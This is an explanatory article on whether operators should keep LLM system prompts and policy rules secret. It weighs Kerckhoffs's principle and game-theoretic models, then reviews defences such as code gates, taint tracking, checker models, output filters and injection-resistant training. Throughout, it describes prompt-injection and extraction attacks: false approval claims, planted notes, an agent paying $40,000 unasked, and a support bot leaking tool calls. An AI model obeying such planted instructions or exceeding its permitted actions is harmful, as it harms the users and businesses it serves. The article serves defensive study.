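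Sakib and colleagues could have made a clean comparison by running their adaptive attacker twice, once with a description of the defence and once without. But that would have measured how much it helps to know a checking procedure, whereas a leaked system prompt more often reveals what an assistant must refuse.

### Right and wrong details

The best-controlled experiment tested a much smaller piece of knowledge, the names of the customer and the model. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) injected a message telling a banking agent running on GPT-4o to disclose customer data. They varied only whether the message used the right names.

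| Names in the injected message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither name | 12.69% |
| Correct model | 14.25% |
| Correct customer | 15.8% |
| Both correct | 16.79% |
| Wrong customer or wrong model | 11.1% |

Getting both names right raised the attack's success rate by 4.1 points, about a third of the original rate, while a wrong name lowered it by 1.6 points. This part of the study used only 16 user tasks, so differences of this size could depend on a handful of cases. Fu and colleagues report a similar pattern in earlier experiments on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, where correct names helped the attack modestly but wrong ones harmed it substantially. They also warn against applying the result to rules. A customer's name can make a message more believable, whereas an attacker can learn from a rule what to ask for.

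The penalty for wrong names still matters for leaks because attackers rarely know how accurate an extracted prompt is. In the airline and NVIDIA tests, attackers had the exact policy, but most of the texts recovered in the study of 41 models were vague summaries. An attacker working from one of those might gain less than CRAFT did, and relying on an invented exception could lower the attacker's success rate. To measure this, the clean test would need another group that receives a flawed copy of the rules.

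It is also unclear which attackers gain most. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that a stored collection of attack strategies helped a weaker attacking model much more than a stronger one. If rule text works the same way, leaks mainly help attackers who couldn't have found the gaps themselves. In the airline results, however, the stronger model gained more. CRAFT's planning and policy analysis added an average of 18.3 points for GPT-4o but only 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the smaller model was worse at carrying out the plan.

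## Does keeping the rules secret make a system safer?

Attackers who have the rules seem to do at least somewhat better than those who don't, which is a reason to hide them. But security engineers have distrusted relying on secrecy for more than a century, because a system that is safe only while nobody knows how it works can fail all at once.

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the cipher "must not require secrecy" and that the enemy can steal it "without causing trouble" (translation from Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023). By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant hiding the tables, code dictionaries and machines that make up the system. The key, a word or number that the correspondents agree on, stays secret. His third requirement is that they must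 be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

Kerckhoffs reasoned that if every officer carried a copy of the code dictionary, the army could lose one in any engagement. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

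Under the principle, designers should assume that the enemy has everything except the key, but they don't have to publish the system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

### Is there a key in a system prompt?

Petitcolas concludes from the second and third requirements that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily. A hidden list of refusal rules does badly on both counts, because the whole text is secret and the kitchenware shop can't replace its £50 cap without changing how much it refunds. Rewording the rules doesn't help much, because an attacker who knows that the shop makes an exception for damaged goods can still use that knowledge.

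Outsiders can often guess a refund rule because it has to suit the business, whereas a key only has to be unknown and so can be random. They can also search for a limit much faster than for a key. Someone trying 1,024 possible keys one by one needs about 512 guesses on average, because each wrong guess rules out only one key. The halving search finds a refund cap among 1,024 possible values with ten questions.

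So if an assistant has anything like a key, it is something separate from the rules, such as a customer's password or the secret token in IBM's retail test, which the attacker couldn't learn from the policy. The tier code "GOLD_42A" in SecureFlag's example makes a poor key because the prompt contains it and every customer in the tier shares it. A single leak exposes it for all of them.

### What secrecy can buy

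Even critics of secrecy accept that it can make an attack harder. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) compare debates about openness in computer security and AI. They agree that if a company builds a system as well as it can and then hides how it works, attackers may have more trouble finding a weakness because they must first work out what they are attacking. With an assistant, attackers usually do this by sending it messages, which the operator can record and limit.

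Some limits work only while they are unknown. Suppose the shop refers customers to its fraud staff after three damage claims in 90 days. A dishonest customer who knows this will make two claims and wait. Hall and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it. They know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its details are public.

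A limit like this can also be harder to find by probing than the refund cap, as long as the shop refers customers without telling them. If customers can't tell when they have crossed the limit, they can't use the answers to narrow it down. But the shop doesn't need to put the number in the system prompt, where the assistant might disclose it, because a separate fraud program can count the claims.

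Secrecy also delays attackers, though sometimes only briefly. A jailbreaker reportedly posted the prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 within hours of its launch, while a small shop's prompt might go unnoticed for years. Some military experts in the 1880s similarly argued that a cipher was good enough if it took three or four hours to break, because wartime orders rarely needed to stay secret for longer.

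Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay important for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that once the enemy has broken one message, it can instantly read any other that uses the same key. The second point applies to prompts too. An attacker who extracts the shop's rules can use them in every conversation until the shop changes them, and can pass them on to people who could not have extracted them themselves.

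### What secrecy costs

Hall and colleagues warn most about false confidence. They mainly criticize relying on secrecy as the chief protection, rather than using it as one measure among several. If the shop believes that nobody will find out about the damaged-goods exception, it has less reason to ask for the broken saucepan back before it pays. That belief would be unwise, because telling a model not to reveal its prompt does little to keep the prompt secret.

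Secrecy also keeps out people who might report a flaw. In the years around 2000, organisations released data about individuals after removing names and other identifying details, believing that this made the data anonymous. Some experts doubted it, but according to Hall and colleagues, organisations began to take the risk more seriously only after researchers showed they could identify people in data from sources such as Netflix and AOL. These outside attacks improved later practice, but nobody could take back the data already published. An operator, by contrast, can change a rule in a prompt after someone finds a gap in it.

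Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's point that open-source software is safer only when people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly. But hardly anyone is likely to study a kitchenware shop's refund rules for the public good.

Secrecy also harms users, who can't see the rules that govern them. Hiding the damaged-goods exception could easily hurt honest customers more than dishonest ones, because honest customers may not think to mention the damage, while dishonest ones may well guess that it matters.

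The stakes are higher when an automated system helps decide someone's welfare claim or bail and the person can't opt out. Hall and colleagues accept that most people will never understand such a system in detail, but argue that openness still protects them because researchers and regulators can examine the system on their behalf. The European Union's AI Act gives people some legal rights to know about such decisions.

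### Publishing part of the rules

An operator can publish some of its rules and withhold others. Hall and colleagues describe openness as a way of deciding what to disclose, to whom and with what consequences, and say it doesn't require revealing every detail. Security researchers already disclose software flaws in stages, normally telling the company privately first, then publishing after it has had time to fix the flaw.

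The shop could treat its rules similarly. It could publish the £50 cap, the damaged-goods exception and the evidence it requires on its returns page, show the whole prompt to an outside tester, and tell only its fraud staff how many damage claims lead to a referral. If the tester found that the assistant would name cheaper rivals, the shop could fix the rule before anyone else heard about the gap.

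Hall and colleagues warn, however, that outsiders can't fully understand a system without knowing the measures it uses. A tester who doesn't know the fraud limit, for instance, can't judge whether it mostly catches cheats or honest customers whose courier was careless.

The paper is about AI in general and doesn't test any of this on system prompts. It draws on decades of experience in computer security, which rests more on shared belief than on data.

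### A model of who finds the flaws

One of its co-authors, Sunoo Park, has since tried to support the belief more rigorously. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, published in October 2026, Park and Park present what they describe as the first game-theoretic models of the question. Game theory studies how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose.

The models contain good hackers, who report the flaws they find, and bad hackers, who exploit or sell them. Each hacker chooses a system to examine, or none. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one costs $k$, which stands for the extra time, effort and legal risk. The first person to find a flaw in a system "wins" it. If $n$ hackers examine the same system, hacker $i$ wins with probability

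$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(s_j)}$$

where $s_i$ is the hacker's skill and $w$ converts skill into a weight. If two hackers have weights of 3 and 1, they win 75% and 25% of the time.

In the simplest version there are two hackers, one open system and one closed system. Winning is worth $V_B$ to a bad hacker and a smaller amount, $V_G$, to a good one. Park and Park justify this with interviews in which hackers described being offered "life-changing money" for a flaw, while those who report flaws may get only a modest reward or a better reputation. A hacker with reward $V$ prefers the closed system when

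$$V\,(p_{\text{closed}} - p_{\text{open}}) > k$$

A hacker will inspect a closed system only if it offers a better chance of winning, usually because fewer rivals are examining it, and if that improvement is worth the effort. The improvement is the same for two equally skilled hackers, so the one with the larger reward is more willing to make the effort. The effort of inspection therefore discourages good hackers more than bad ones, who stand to gain more.

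Take two hackers with equal skill, each with a 20% chance of being bad. Winning is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 3 to a good one, and examining the closed system costs 2. Suppose that bad hackers choose the closed system and good hackers choose the open one. Someone who examines the closed system then has a rival there 20% of the time, and so wins with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.9$. On the open system, the probability is $0.2 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.6$. The expected payoffs are:

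| | Closed system | Open system |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad hacker** | 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |
| **Good hacker** | 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |

Neither kind of hacker would gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. A bad hacker wins the closed system whenever at least one of the two hackers is bad, or $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the time, and never wins the open one. If both systems were open and each hacker picked one at random, a bad hacker would win any given system only 15% of the time, so hiding one system makes it more dangerous and the other safer.

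The result changes with the cost of inspection. These are the equilibria in which both hackers follow the same strategy:

| Cost of examining the closed system | Bad hacker wins the closed system | Bad hacker wins the open system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 19% | 11% |
| 6 | 0% | 20% |

At a cost of 6, secrecy fully protects the closed system because nobody examines it. A bad hacker who had it to themselves would make 10 − 6 = 4, less than the 5 they expect from competing over the open one. Park and Park exclude this case from their result for two hackers by requiring $V_B \ge 2k$. In this example, secrecy is harmful when it deters people who would help but not people who want to steal.

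The two-hacker result compares who finds the flaw first in each system, given that somebody finds it. Park and Park's larger models have many hackers with varying motivation, and also allow for the chance that nobody looks. Park and Park prove that if there are enough hackers, and very high rewards are sufficiently more common among bad hackers than good ones, a good hacker is more likely to find the flaw first in an open system than in a closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to.

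The number of hackers needed can be small. In calculations where a fifth of hackers are bad, between 6 and 63 hackers are enough if the good hackers' average motivation is at most three quarters of the bad hackers'. When the two averages are almost equal, at 1.9 and 2, the number ranges from 15 to 4,303, depending on the cost of inspection and how much skill matters. These are cautious upper bounds, so fewer hackers may be enough.

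### Do prompt rules fit the model?

The proof for large numbers of hackers holds only if at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. If everyone has to pay even a little, only the most motivated will examine anything as the number of hackers grows, and the mix of good and bad hackers among them may end up the same for open and closed systems. Park and Park still expect open systems to be safer for realistic numbers of hackers.

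A published prompt comes close to meeting the condition. Anyone can read it, and an honest customer may notice a gap by accident. Whether enough people will look is another matter. In the larger models, if an average of $m$ hackers examine a system, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - e^{-m}$$

The chance of at least one hacker is 99.3% when the average is five, but only 9.5% when the average is 0.1. Anthropic's prompts attract plenty of attention from researchers and bloggers, but the shop's would probably attract very little. Publishing the shop's full prompt might therefore help a few dishonest customers without bringing in anyone to report the gaps.

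Hidden prompts don't fit the model's idea of a closed system very well either. In the model, each hacker has to inspect the system separately, but one person can extract a prompt and post it online so that nobody else has to. The operator may then have the disadvantages of both open and closed systems, since attackers can read the rules but honest researchers aren't invited to report problems.

In Park and Park's model, openness includes good documentation, promises not to sue researchers and payments for reporting flaws, as well as publishing text. Hall and colleagues note that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage research into the tools' weaknesses. If a company publishes its prompt but bans people from testing it, the rules become easier to read, but it is no easier to find out whether they work.

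The models also end when somebody finds a flaw, on the assumption that a good hacker's report leads to a repair. That assumption is reasonable for a gap in a rule's wording, which an operator can often close by adding a sentence, as Anthropic did with the airline's policy on flight changes. It is much less reasonable for a prompt injection that gets the AI model to ignore the whole system prompt, because rewriting one rule won't stop it. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may have more in common with biosecurity than with computer security, mainly because its weaknesses are similarly difficult to fix.

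AI is also making software flaws quicker to find, and human developers are struggling to repair them as quickly. Park and Park argue that this could strengthen their result, since good hackers have less reason to look for flaws if nobody fixes them, and they would give up on closed systems first. That may be right about who finds a flaw first, but if a company doesn't repair a reported flaw, a bad hacker can still find it later. A good hacker finding it first then no longer makes the system much safer.

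### What AI developers publish

The large AI companies already publish some of their rules, but they have made different choices about which parts.

| Company | What it publishes | What those documents leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The core prompt for its Claude apps, with earlier versions, and the constitution it uses in training | Variants such as the prompt for web search, the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, and exactly what sets off its warnings |
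| xAI | The prompt for Grok | Refusals that come from training or from separate filters |
| OpenAI | The *Model Spec*, and the Codex CLI prompts in open-source code | The full text of the system messages that OpenAI adds to conversations |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* explains the purpose of many rules but does not give the exact wording the model receives. xAI instead publishes the wording. Anthropic publishes some of both, with the aims in its constitution and the wording in its prompts.

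An attacker looking for a gap would generally learn more from the instructions' exact wording than from a statement of their aims. Outsiders can also check the wording more easily, as researchers did with Grok's instructions and Simon Willison did with Anthropic's copyright rule. With only a statement of aims, a user who gets an unexpected refusal can't tell whether a hidden instruction, a filter or a training failure caused it.

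None of these documents covers the prompts that other businesses write for their own assistants. A customer of the kitchenware shop could read everything the model's developer has published and still not know about the £50 cap, which the shop would have to publish itself.

### OWASP's advice

OWASP's 2025 guidance advises operators not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. A leaked prompt can let someone into a database if the operator put the password in it, or let someone act as an administrator if the operator left permission checks to the model. In both cases, the real mistake is the operator's design rather than the leak.

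The same guidance lists the exposure of internal rules as a risk and says information about decision-making "should be kept confidential". OWASP doesn't explain how this fits with its advice that a prompt isn't a secret. Operators can follow both by not revealing their rules unnecessarily and by building the system so that nothing serious happens when the rules get out. That would match the distinction Hall and colleagues make between relying on secrecy and having it as an extra protection.

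OWASP published its new list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SecureFlag's guide to the list's wider entry on hidden text advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all such text. It rates a leak by what the text contains and how much the application depends on hiding it. Ratings range from informative, if the text has no secrets or security rules, to critical, if it contains passwords or if secrecy is what stops people from doing things they aren't allowed to do. On that scale, leaking the shop's £50 cap would be minor if the payment code enforces the cap, but leaking the damaged-goods exception would be more serious if the shop pays everyone who claims it.

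The advice not to use a prompt as a security control is too strong if taken literally. In NVIDIA's tests of single forbidden requests, assistants broke the rules far less often when they had the written policy. A written rule is therefore a useful control against ordinary requests, even though it often fails against a persistent attacker. Some rules also have no simple equivalent in code. A program can block a refund of £80, but it can't easily recognise every way of discussing another customer. OWASP partly allows for this, because it includes the words "where possible" in its advice to avoid using prompts to control behaviour.

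A leak can also harm a business even when its weak check is the real problem. If the shop can't yet confirm that a saucepan arrived broken, publishing the exception could bring in false claims from people who wouldn't have thought of making one. The increase would probably be small for such an obvious excuse, but it could be much larger for an exception like the tier code. The shop would have good reason to keep that kind of rule secret while it builds a proper check, but it should plan for the rule to leak before the check is ready.

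## Which defences hold when the attacker has read the rules?

An operator can apply Kerckhoffs's principle to each defence by asking how much protection would remain if its full description were public.

OWASP's 2025 guidance recommends that operators keep passwords and other sensitive data out of the system prompt, avoid relying on the prompt for strict control of behaviour, run guardrails outside the model, and enforce permissions in code. If an assistant's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP suggests separate agents, each with only the access its task requires. The guidance includes no measurements, but several studies from 2026 tested these kinds of defences.

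### Moving the refund cap into code

The kitchenware shop's assistant doesn't move money itself. It sends a refund request, with an order number and an amount, to the payment program, so the shop can put its cap there. Let $a$ be the amount requested, $r$ the amount already refunded on the order and $p$ the price paid. The program pays only if

$$r + a \le L, \qquad L = \begin{cases} p & \text{if staff have logged the damage} \\ \min(50,\, p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

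The program must read $r$, $p$ and the damage log from the shop's own database. If the assistant could report the damage itself, a dishonest customer would only have to convince the assistant, and moving the rule into code would achieve very little.

An attacker who reads this code learns the cap and the one way to lift it. To get £80 back for an undamaged pan, they would have to deceive the staff who inspect it. Another line of code could enforce the 30-day limit on each customer's refunds. The cap should stay in the prompt as well, or the assistant will promise refunds that the program then rejects.

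### Turning a written policy into checks

A programmer can write one such check in an afternoon, but a long policy may need dozens. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that produces these checks automatically. It splits a policy into clauses and has a language model turn each clause into candidate rules. For each rule, the model picks a condition from a fixed list and names the tools the rule covers. The system does this five times and keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the runs.

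Ordinary code then checks for rules that can't work. In an online shop, for example, the model turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in. When the team switched off all these checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work.

The surviving rules run in a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate decides in microseconds without using a language model. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements. If a planted document convinces the agent that the user has approved a payment, the facts the gate uses don't change.

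Yu and colleagues tested the gate with a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent:

| Test | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes to records that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Online shop: changes to records that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Banking: prompt injections that succeeded | 46.5% | 0% |
| Banking: injections written with knowledge of the rules | 34.7% | 0% |

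The team counted violations in the first two rows using hand-written rules separate from the gate. Many of the airline violations were second changes made after the customer had confirmed only once. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline figure without the gate falls to 36.8%, but the gate is still a large improvement. With the gate, the agent made far fewer changes (116 compared with 353) but completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 39.2%, so it didn't avoid violations simply by doing nothing. The increase in completed tasks could be due to chance, but the agent did become significantly more likely to succeed several times in a row.

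The last row comes closest to testing an attacker who has read the rules. The injected text claimed that the conditions the gate checks had been met, such as that the account holder had requested the payment and that the recipient was already known. In 61 of 144 cases, the agent tried to pay the attacker or set a password the attacker had chosen, and the gate blocked every attempt. Seven of the nine attack goals depended on paying someone the user had neither named nor paid before, which an attacker can't change by knowing the rule.

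The result is limited because the team wrote both the banking policy, since the benchmark has no written one, and the informed attack. The attack also used fixed text that didn't adapt to the gate's replies.

### What the gate still lets through

Some injections got the agent to send money to people already in the user's payment history, which the rules allow. This happened in 8 of 288 standard cases and 7 of 144 informed-attack cases. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, it happened in 11 of 140 cases. In one of them, the agent sent $40,000 in four instalments when the user had only asked a question. The money went to innocent people in these tests, but an attacker who had once been a legitimate payee could presumably exploit the same weakness.

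Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could also get into the history by sending the user an unsolicited payment, and would then count as a known contact. Their zero results don't cover this, because attackers in the benchmark can edit text in existing records but can't create new ones. Counting only people the user has paid as known contacts, or requiring confirmation, could close this route.

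Other failures come from translating the policy into rules. Of the 40 violations that remained in the online shop, 21 broke two clauses that the system had never turned into rules, including one about where refunds may go. Someone with both the policy and the compiled rules could find such omissions by comparing them. The rule gap can therefore reappear between the policy and the code, even if the policy is well written.

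The translation can also be too broad. The airline's policy bans changes to basic economy flights but permits upgrades to a better cabin, and the translated rule blocked both. That rule would stop the trick Claude Opus 4.5 found, which was to upgrade first and then change the flight, but it would also block passengers who only want to upgrade.

The cost to honest users varies enormously with the kind of work:

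| Type of work | Tasks completed without the gate | Tasks completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The differences for travel and banking could be chance. The large drop on Slack is real, because the gate mostly allows only recipients and web pages the user has named. To summarise an article a colleague posted, the agent has to open a link it found in a message, which is also what an injection would have it do. The kitchenware shop would probably be closer to banking, since most of its customers ask about their own orders.

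### A guarantee with conditions

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, offer a formal guarantee that an agent can't carry out an action its policy forbids. Their system, FORGE, first circulated in February 2026 under the name PCAS. It keeps a graph of which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, and checks the action against rules in Datalog, a language for logical rules. One rule blocks an email if

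$$\text{ExternalSend}(a) \land \text{Tainted}(a) \land \text{HasSecret}(a)$$

where $a$ is the action and "tainted" means that untrusted material could have influenced it. Taint spreads through the graph. If a summary draws on a stranger's document and an email draws on the summary, the email is tainted too. An attacker who reads this rule can't avoid it by rewording the planted document, because the rule depends on where the text came from.

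In a small test, an agent with only a written instruction not to leak data sent secret files to the attacker in all five trials, while no files got out with FORGE. On the AgentDojo benchmark, FORGE reduced successful injections from 14.1% to 0.9%, and most of that 0.9% were attempts that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark still counted as successful. Here too, the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks, down from 83.7% to 62.5%.

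The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE, the facts it receives are accurate and the policy correctly expresses what the operator wants. Code that opens its own network connection can bypass the monitored software libraries, and tasks running in parallel can produce messages that the graph misses. In the AgentDojo tests, the attacks that actually succeeded did so through the agent's final written answers, which FORGE didn't check.

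Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE can't recover a condition the policy omits. A language model that translates the policy into Datalog may also drop a clause or invent one, so they recommend checking that every requirement has a rule (coverage) and that every rule has a basis in the original text (faithfulness).

Even an accurate translation can contain a weak exception. Some of FORGE's airline rules depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling, and the published policy identifies that reason by searching for keywords. A passenger who had read those rules would know which reason to give and how to phrase it. FORGE would then enforce the policy as written and let the passenger cancel, unless another rule checked the reason against a record.

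### Checking claims against records

The criticism of FORGE's keywords comes from *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a June paper that presents a different kind of check. It found that 29 of the 43 requirements in an airline policy depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. For example, a program that sees only the final booking request can't tell whether the customer agreed to the price.

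PolicyGuard is a second language model that reads the whole conversation before the agent changes any record. It compares the proposed change with the policy and a checklist, then either lets it through or tells the agent what is missing. It is instructed to trust only values that tool results confirm, not the user's claims. If a kitchenware customer said that staff had already confirmed the damage by phone, PolicyGuard would look for a record of that confirmation and block the refund if there was none.

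Kang and colleagues tested this on 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker. In one attack, the customer claimed that a supervisor had approved the request. In another, the customer claimed to have completed the identity checks earlier. A third planted a note in the airline's data saying that an administrator had approved everything. The table shows the number of tasks that the agent handled correctly in all four attempts:

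| | No attack | False supervisor approval | False earlier checks | Planted note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 18 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| Agent with PolicyGuard | 24 | 21 | 23 | 22 |

PolicyGuard helped in every condition, but each of the three attacks lowered its score from perfect. It also has no rule for distinguishing genuine fields in a record from planted text. It resisted this note, but the wording of all three attacks was fixed in advance, and a persistent attacker who had read PolicyGuard's instructions might do better.

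As a language model, PolicyGuard also makes mistakes. It once accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare, and only the airline's booking system stopped the payment. Another time, it rejected a customer's clear confirmation because the reply wasn't simply "yes".

PolicyGuard doesn't check what an agent promises. If an agent tells a customer that a refund is coming but never issues it, PolicyGuard never runs because no record changes. The kitchenware shop's payment code has the same limitation. It would protect the shop's money, but a customer promised £80 in writing could reasonably complain.

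Yu and colleagues built their own version of this kind of checker and compared it with their gate. Task success didn't differ significantly, but conversations took 74% longer with the checker. When they used a smaller model as the checker, it was significantly less likely than the gate to succeed five times in a row. It makes sense to use code for conditions it can check against a record, and a checking model for conditions that depend on what people said.

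### Filtering what the assistant sends

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) shows what can happen when nothing checks an assistant's replies. It describes Quarkslab's security test of a client's customer support assistant before its public launch. The assistant refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt in more than two hundred attempts. The first 130 attempts obtained nothing, but later ones obtained the assistant's internal tool calls, the output of its safety classifier and procedures written for support staff.

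The client had kept its prompt secret, but this did not protect the rest of its data. El Yadini argues that this was because the prompt's instructions dealt with what people asked, while nothing checked what the assistant sent back. He concludes that filtering the output is the only fix that holds. One client's system can't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates why a refusal to discuss the rules is weak evidence of security.

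A filter can be ordinary code that lets through only the parts of a reply meant for the customer. It can discard tool calls and document labels, and remove links that aren't on an approved list. Publishing this filter would do the shop almost no harm, because an attacker who knows what is on the list still can't add to it.

Filters that judge meaning are easier to evade. A program that looks for home addresses may miss one in an unusual format, and an attacker who knows which formats the program recognises can try others.

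Operators can avoid part of this problem by limiting what the assistant can look up. The shop's order tool could take the customer's identity from the website's login and return only that person's orders. The assistant would then have no other customer's address to disclose, however the question was worded. El Yadini's "only fix" is therefore too strong as a general rule, although filtering is still useful for information the assistant needs but customers shouldn't see.

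### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also make the model itself harder to manipulate. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, published in October, train models to ignore instructions planted in documents, emails and web pages. Their target for the trained model is

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

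where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to input $x$. When a document contains a planted instruction, the trained model should answer as the original model would have answered without it. The team can calculate the right-hand side because it planted the instructions itself and still has the clean documents. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, instead kept the model close to the original's behaviour on the injected documents, which meant staying close to a model that often obeyed the attacker.

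Chen and colleagues also trained on much stronger attacks. For each example, another model tried up to 240 times to find an instruction that worked. They did this with a small Llama model, then reused the resulting attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

In the main test on agents, an attacker had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the original Qwen model, 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version and 8.8% against the new model. The new model did ordinary tasks about as well as the original. The team assumes that attackers know the trusted prompt, the data around the injection and the message format, so this defence doesn't depend on hiding them.

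The attacks that still succeeded took more effort:

| Per successful attack | Without the new training | With the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of queries | 109 | 227 |
| Median number of queries | 53 | 96 |
| Mean cost | $5.92 | $34.90 |
| Median cost | $2.56 | $13.20 |

These figures leave out the failed attacks, which matter more to an attacker. The new model resisted in 73 of the 80 cases. If each of those used all 800 attempts, the attacker made about 60,000 queries for seven successes, or roughly 8,600 per success. Without the new training, attacks succeeded in about 80% of cases, and the same calculation gives about 300 queries per success. By this measure, the training raised the effort almost thirtyfold rather than twofold. However, the averages for the new model come from only seven successful attacks.

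The dollar figures are less reliable than the query counts because they depend on which model the attacker uses. Chen and colleagues have released a cheaper version of the attack that costs less than $200 for all 80 cases, or at most $2.50 per case, even if every attempt fails. A cheaper attack may succeed less often, but operators shouldn't count on $34.90 to deter attackers.

SecPO doesn't protect against malicious users. It could help the shop's assistant ignore instructions hidden in a product review, but it won't stop a customer from falsely claiming that a saucepan arrived broken.

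The successful attacks often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In a second benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so the user might not notice the attack. Agents trained this way therefore still need limits on what they can do.

Developers can also train models on written safety rules, as Anthropic does with its constitution. This suits values that apply in every product, but a small shop that changes its refund cap every few months will usually find it easier to edit a line of code.

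### Defences that depend on concealment

Some operators could disguise the system prompt by rewriting it so that the model can follow it but people can't easily read it. This could make a stolen copy harder to use. But the disguised text has to produce the same behaviour as the original, so ten questions would still reveal the shop's refund cap. The model may also restate the prompt in plain language, since it has to be able to act on the meaning. Disguise is probably slightly better than telling the model not to reveal the prompt, which does little, but neither protects a weak rule once somebody understands it.

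Regularly rewording the rules doesn't fix a weak one either. Random checks are more promising. Suppose the shop pays most small damage claims at once but picks one in ten at random and asks for the item back. It can publish this policy in full, because nobody knows which claims it will pick. Someone who makes ten false claims escapes every check with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so about two times in three the shop catches at least one. Each random choice works like a fresh key that the shop uses once and throws away.

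Vague refusals conceal information too, and the evidence on them is mixed. In the FORK tests, poorly designed explanations helped an attacker who adapted to them, but better ones did not. NOMOS gives the agent the name of the rule it broke and the clause behind it, and in testing no money reached the attacker's account. But the attacks in that test couldn't adapt to the messages, so the result doesn't prove that such openness is always safe. Vague refusals are most useful when a rule's only protection is that people don't know how to satisfy it.

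### Noticing repeated probing

Attackers without the rules usually need many attempts, and even those with the rules may need several. In Quarkslab's test, 130 attempts failed before one succeeded, which would have given the client plenty of chances to notice. Half of the successful attacks on Chen and colleagues' model took 96 queries or more, so a limit of 20 queries would have stopped at least half.

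Attackers can spread their attempts over several accounts, so operators need to look for patterns across conversations. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, attackers can also download a copy and test ideas on it with the leaked prompt, so that only their final attempts reach the operator.

Counting refusals to identify attackers would also flag many honest people. In the NOMOS airline tests, none of the simulated customers was running an attack, yet the gate refused 226 actions over 250 conversations. Most of those refusals happened because the agent acted without a fresh confirmation, which is not the customer's fault.

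When attackers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than attackers. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers a month, 20 of them attackers, and its detector catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 18 attackers and about 100 honest customers, so about 85% of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong. Banning them all would be a bad policy. The shop could instead slow their conversations down or pass their refund requests to a member of staff, so that honest customers wait longer but can still get their refunds.

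A limit of five refund requests a day still works when everyone knows it. A threshold that triggers a detector, such as the shop's fraud limit, is worth keeping private, as long as nothing important depends on it alone.

### Writing and testing a rule that attackers will read

A rule is safer if missing evidence leads to a refusal. NOMOS distinguishes between prohibitions, which block an action when a condition is true, and preconditions, which block it until a condition is true. If the relevant fact is missing, only a precondition blocks the action. The shop should therefore write "Refund more than £50 only after staff have logged the damage" rather than "Do not refund more than £50 if the goods are undamaged." The first version also makes it clear that staff have to provide the evidence.

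The operator can then look for the five weaknesses of written rules, such as a limit that starts again with each order, and decide what will enforce each rule. For the shop, the result might be:

| Rule | What enforces it | What someone who has read it can still try |
|---|---|---|
| £50 refund cap | Payment program, which counts earlier refunds | Claiming up to the cap |
| Exception for damaged goods | Staff, who inspect the returned item | Deceiving the staff |
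| No discussion of other customers | Order tool that returns only the signed-in customer's orders | Taking over someone's account |
| No outside links | Code with a list of approved addresses | Getting the name of a rival shop |
| How to decline | The model, using explanations the shop has approved | Learning conditions they can't easily fake |

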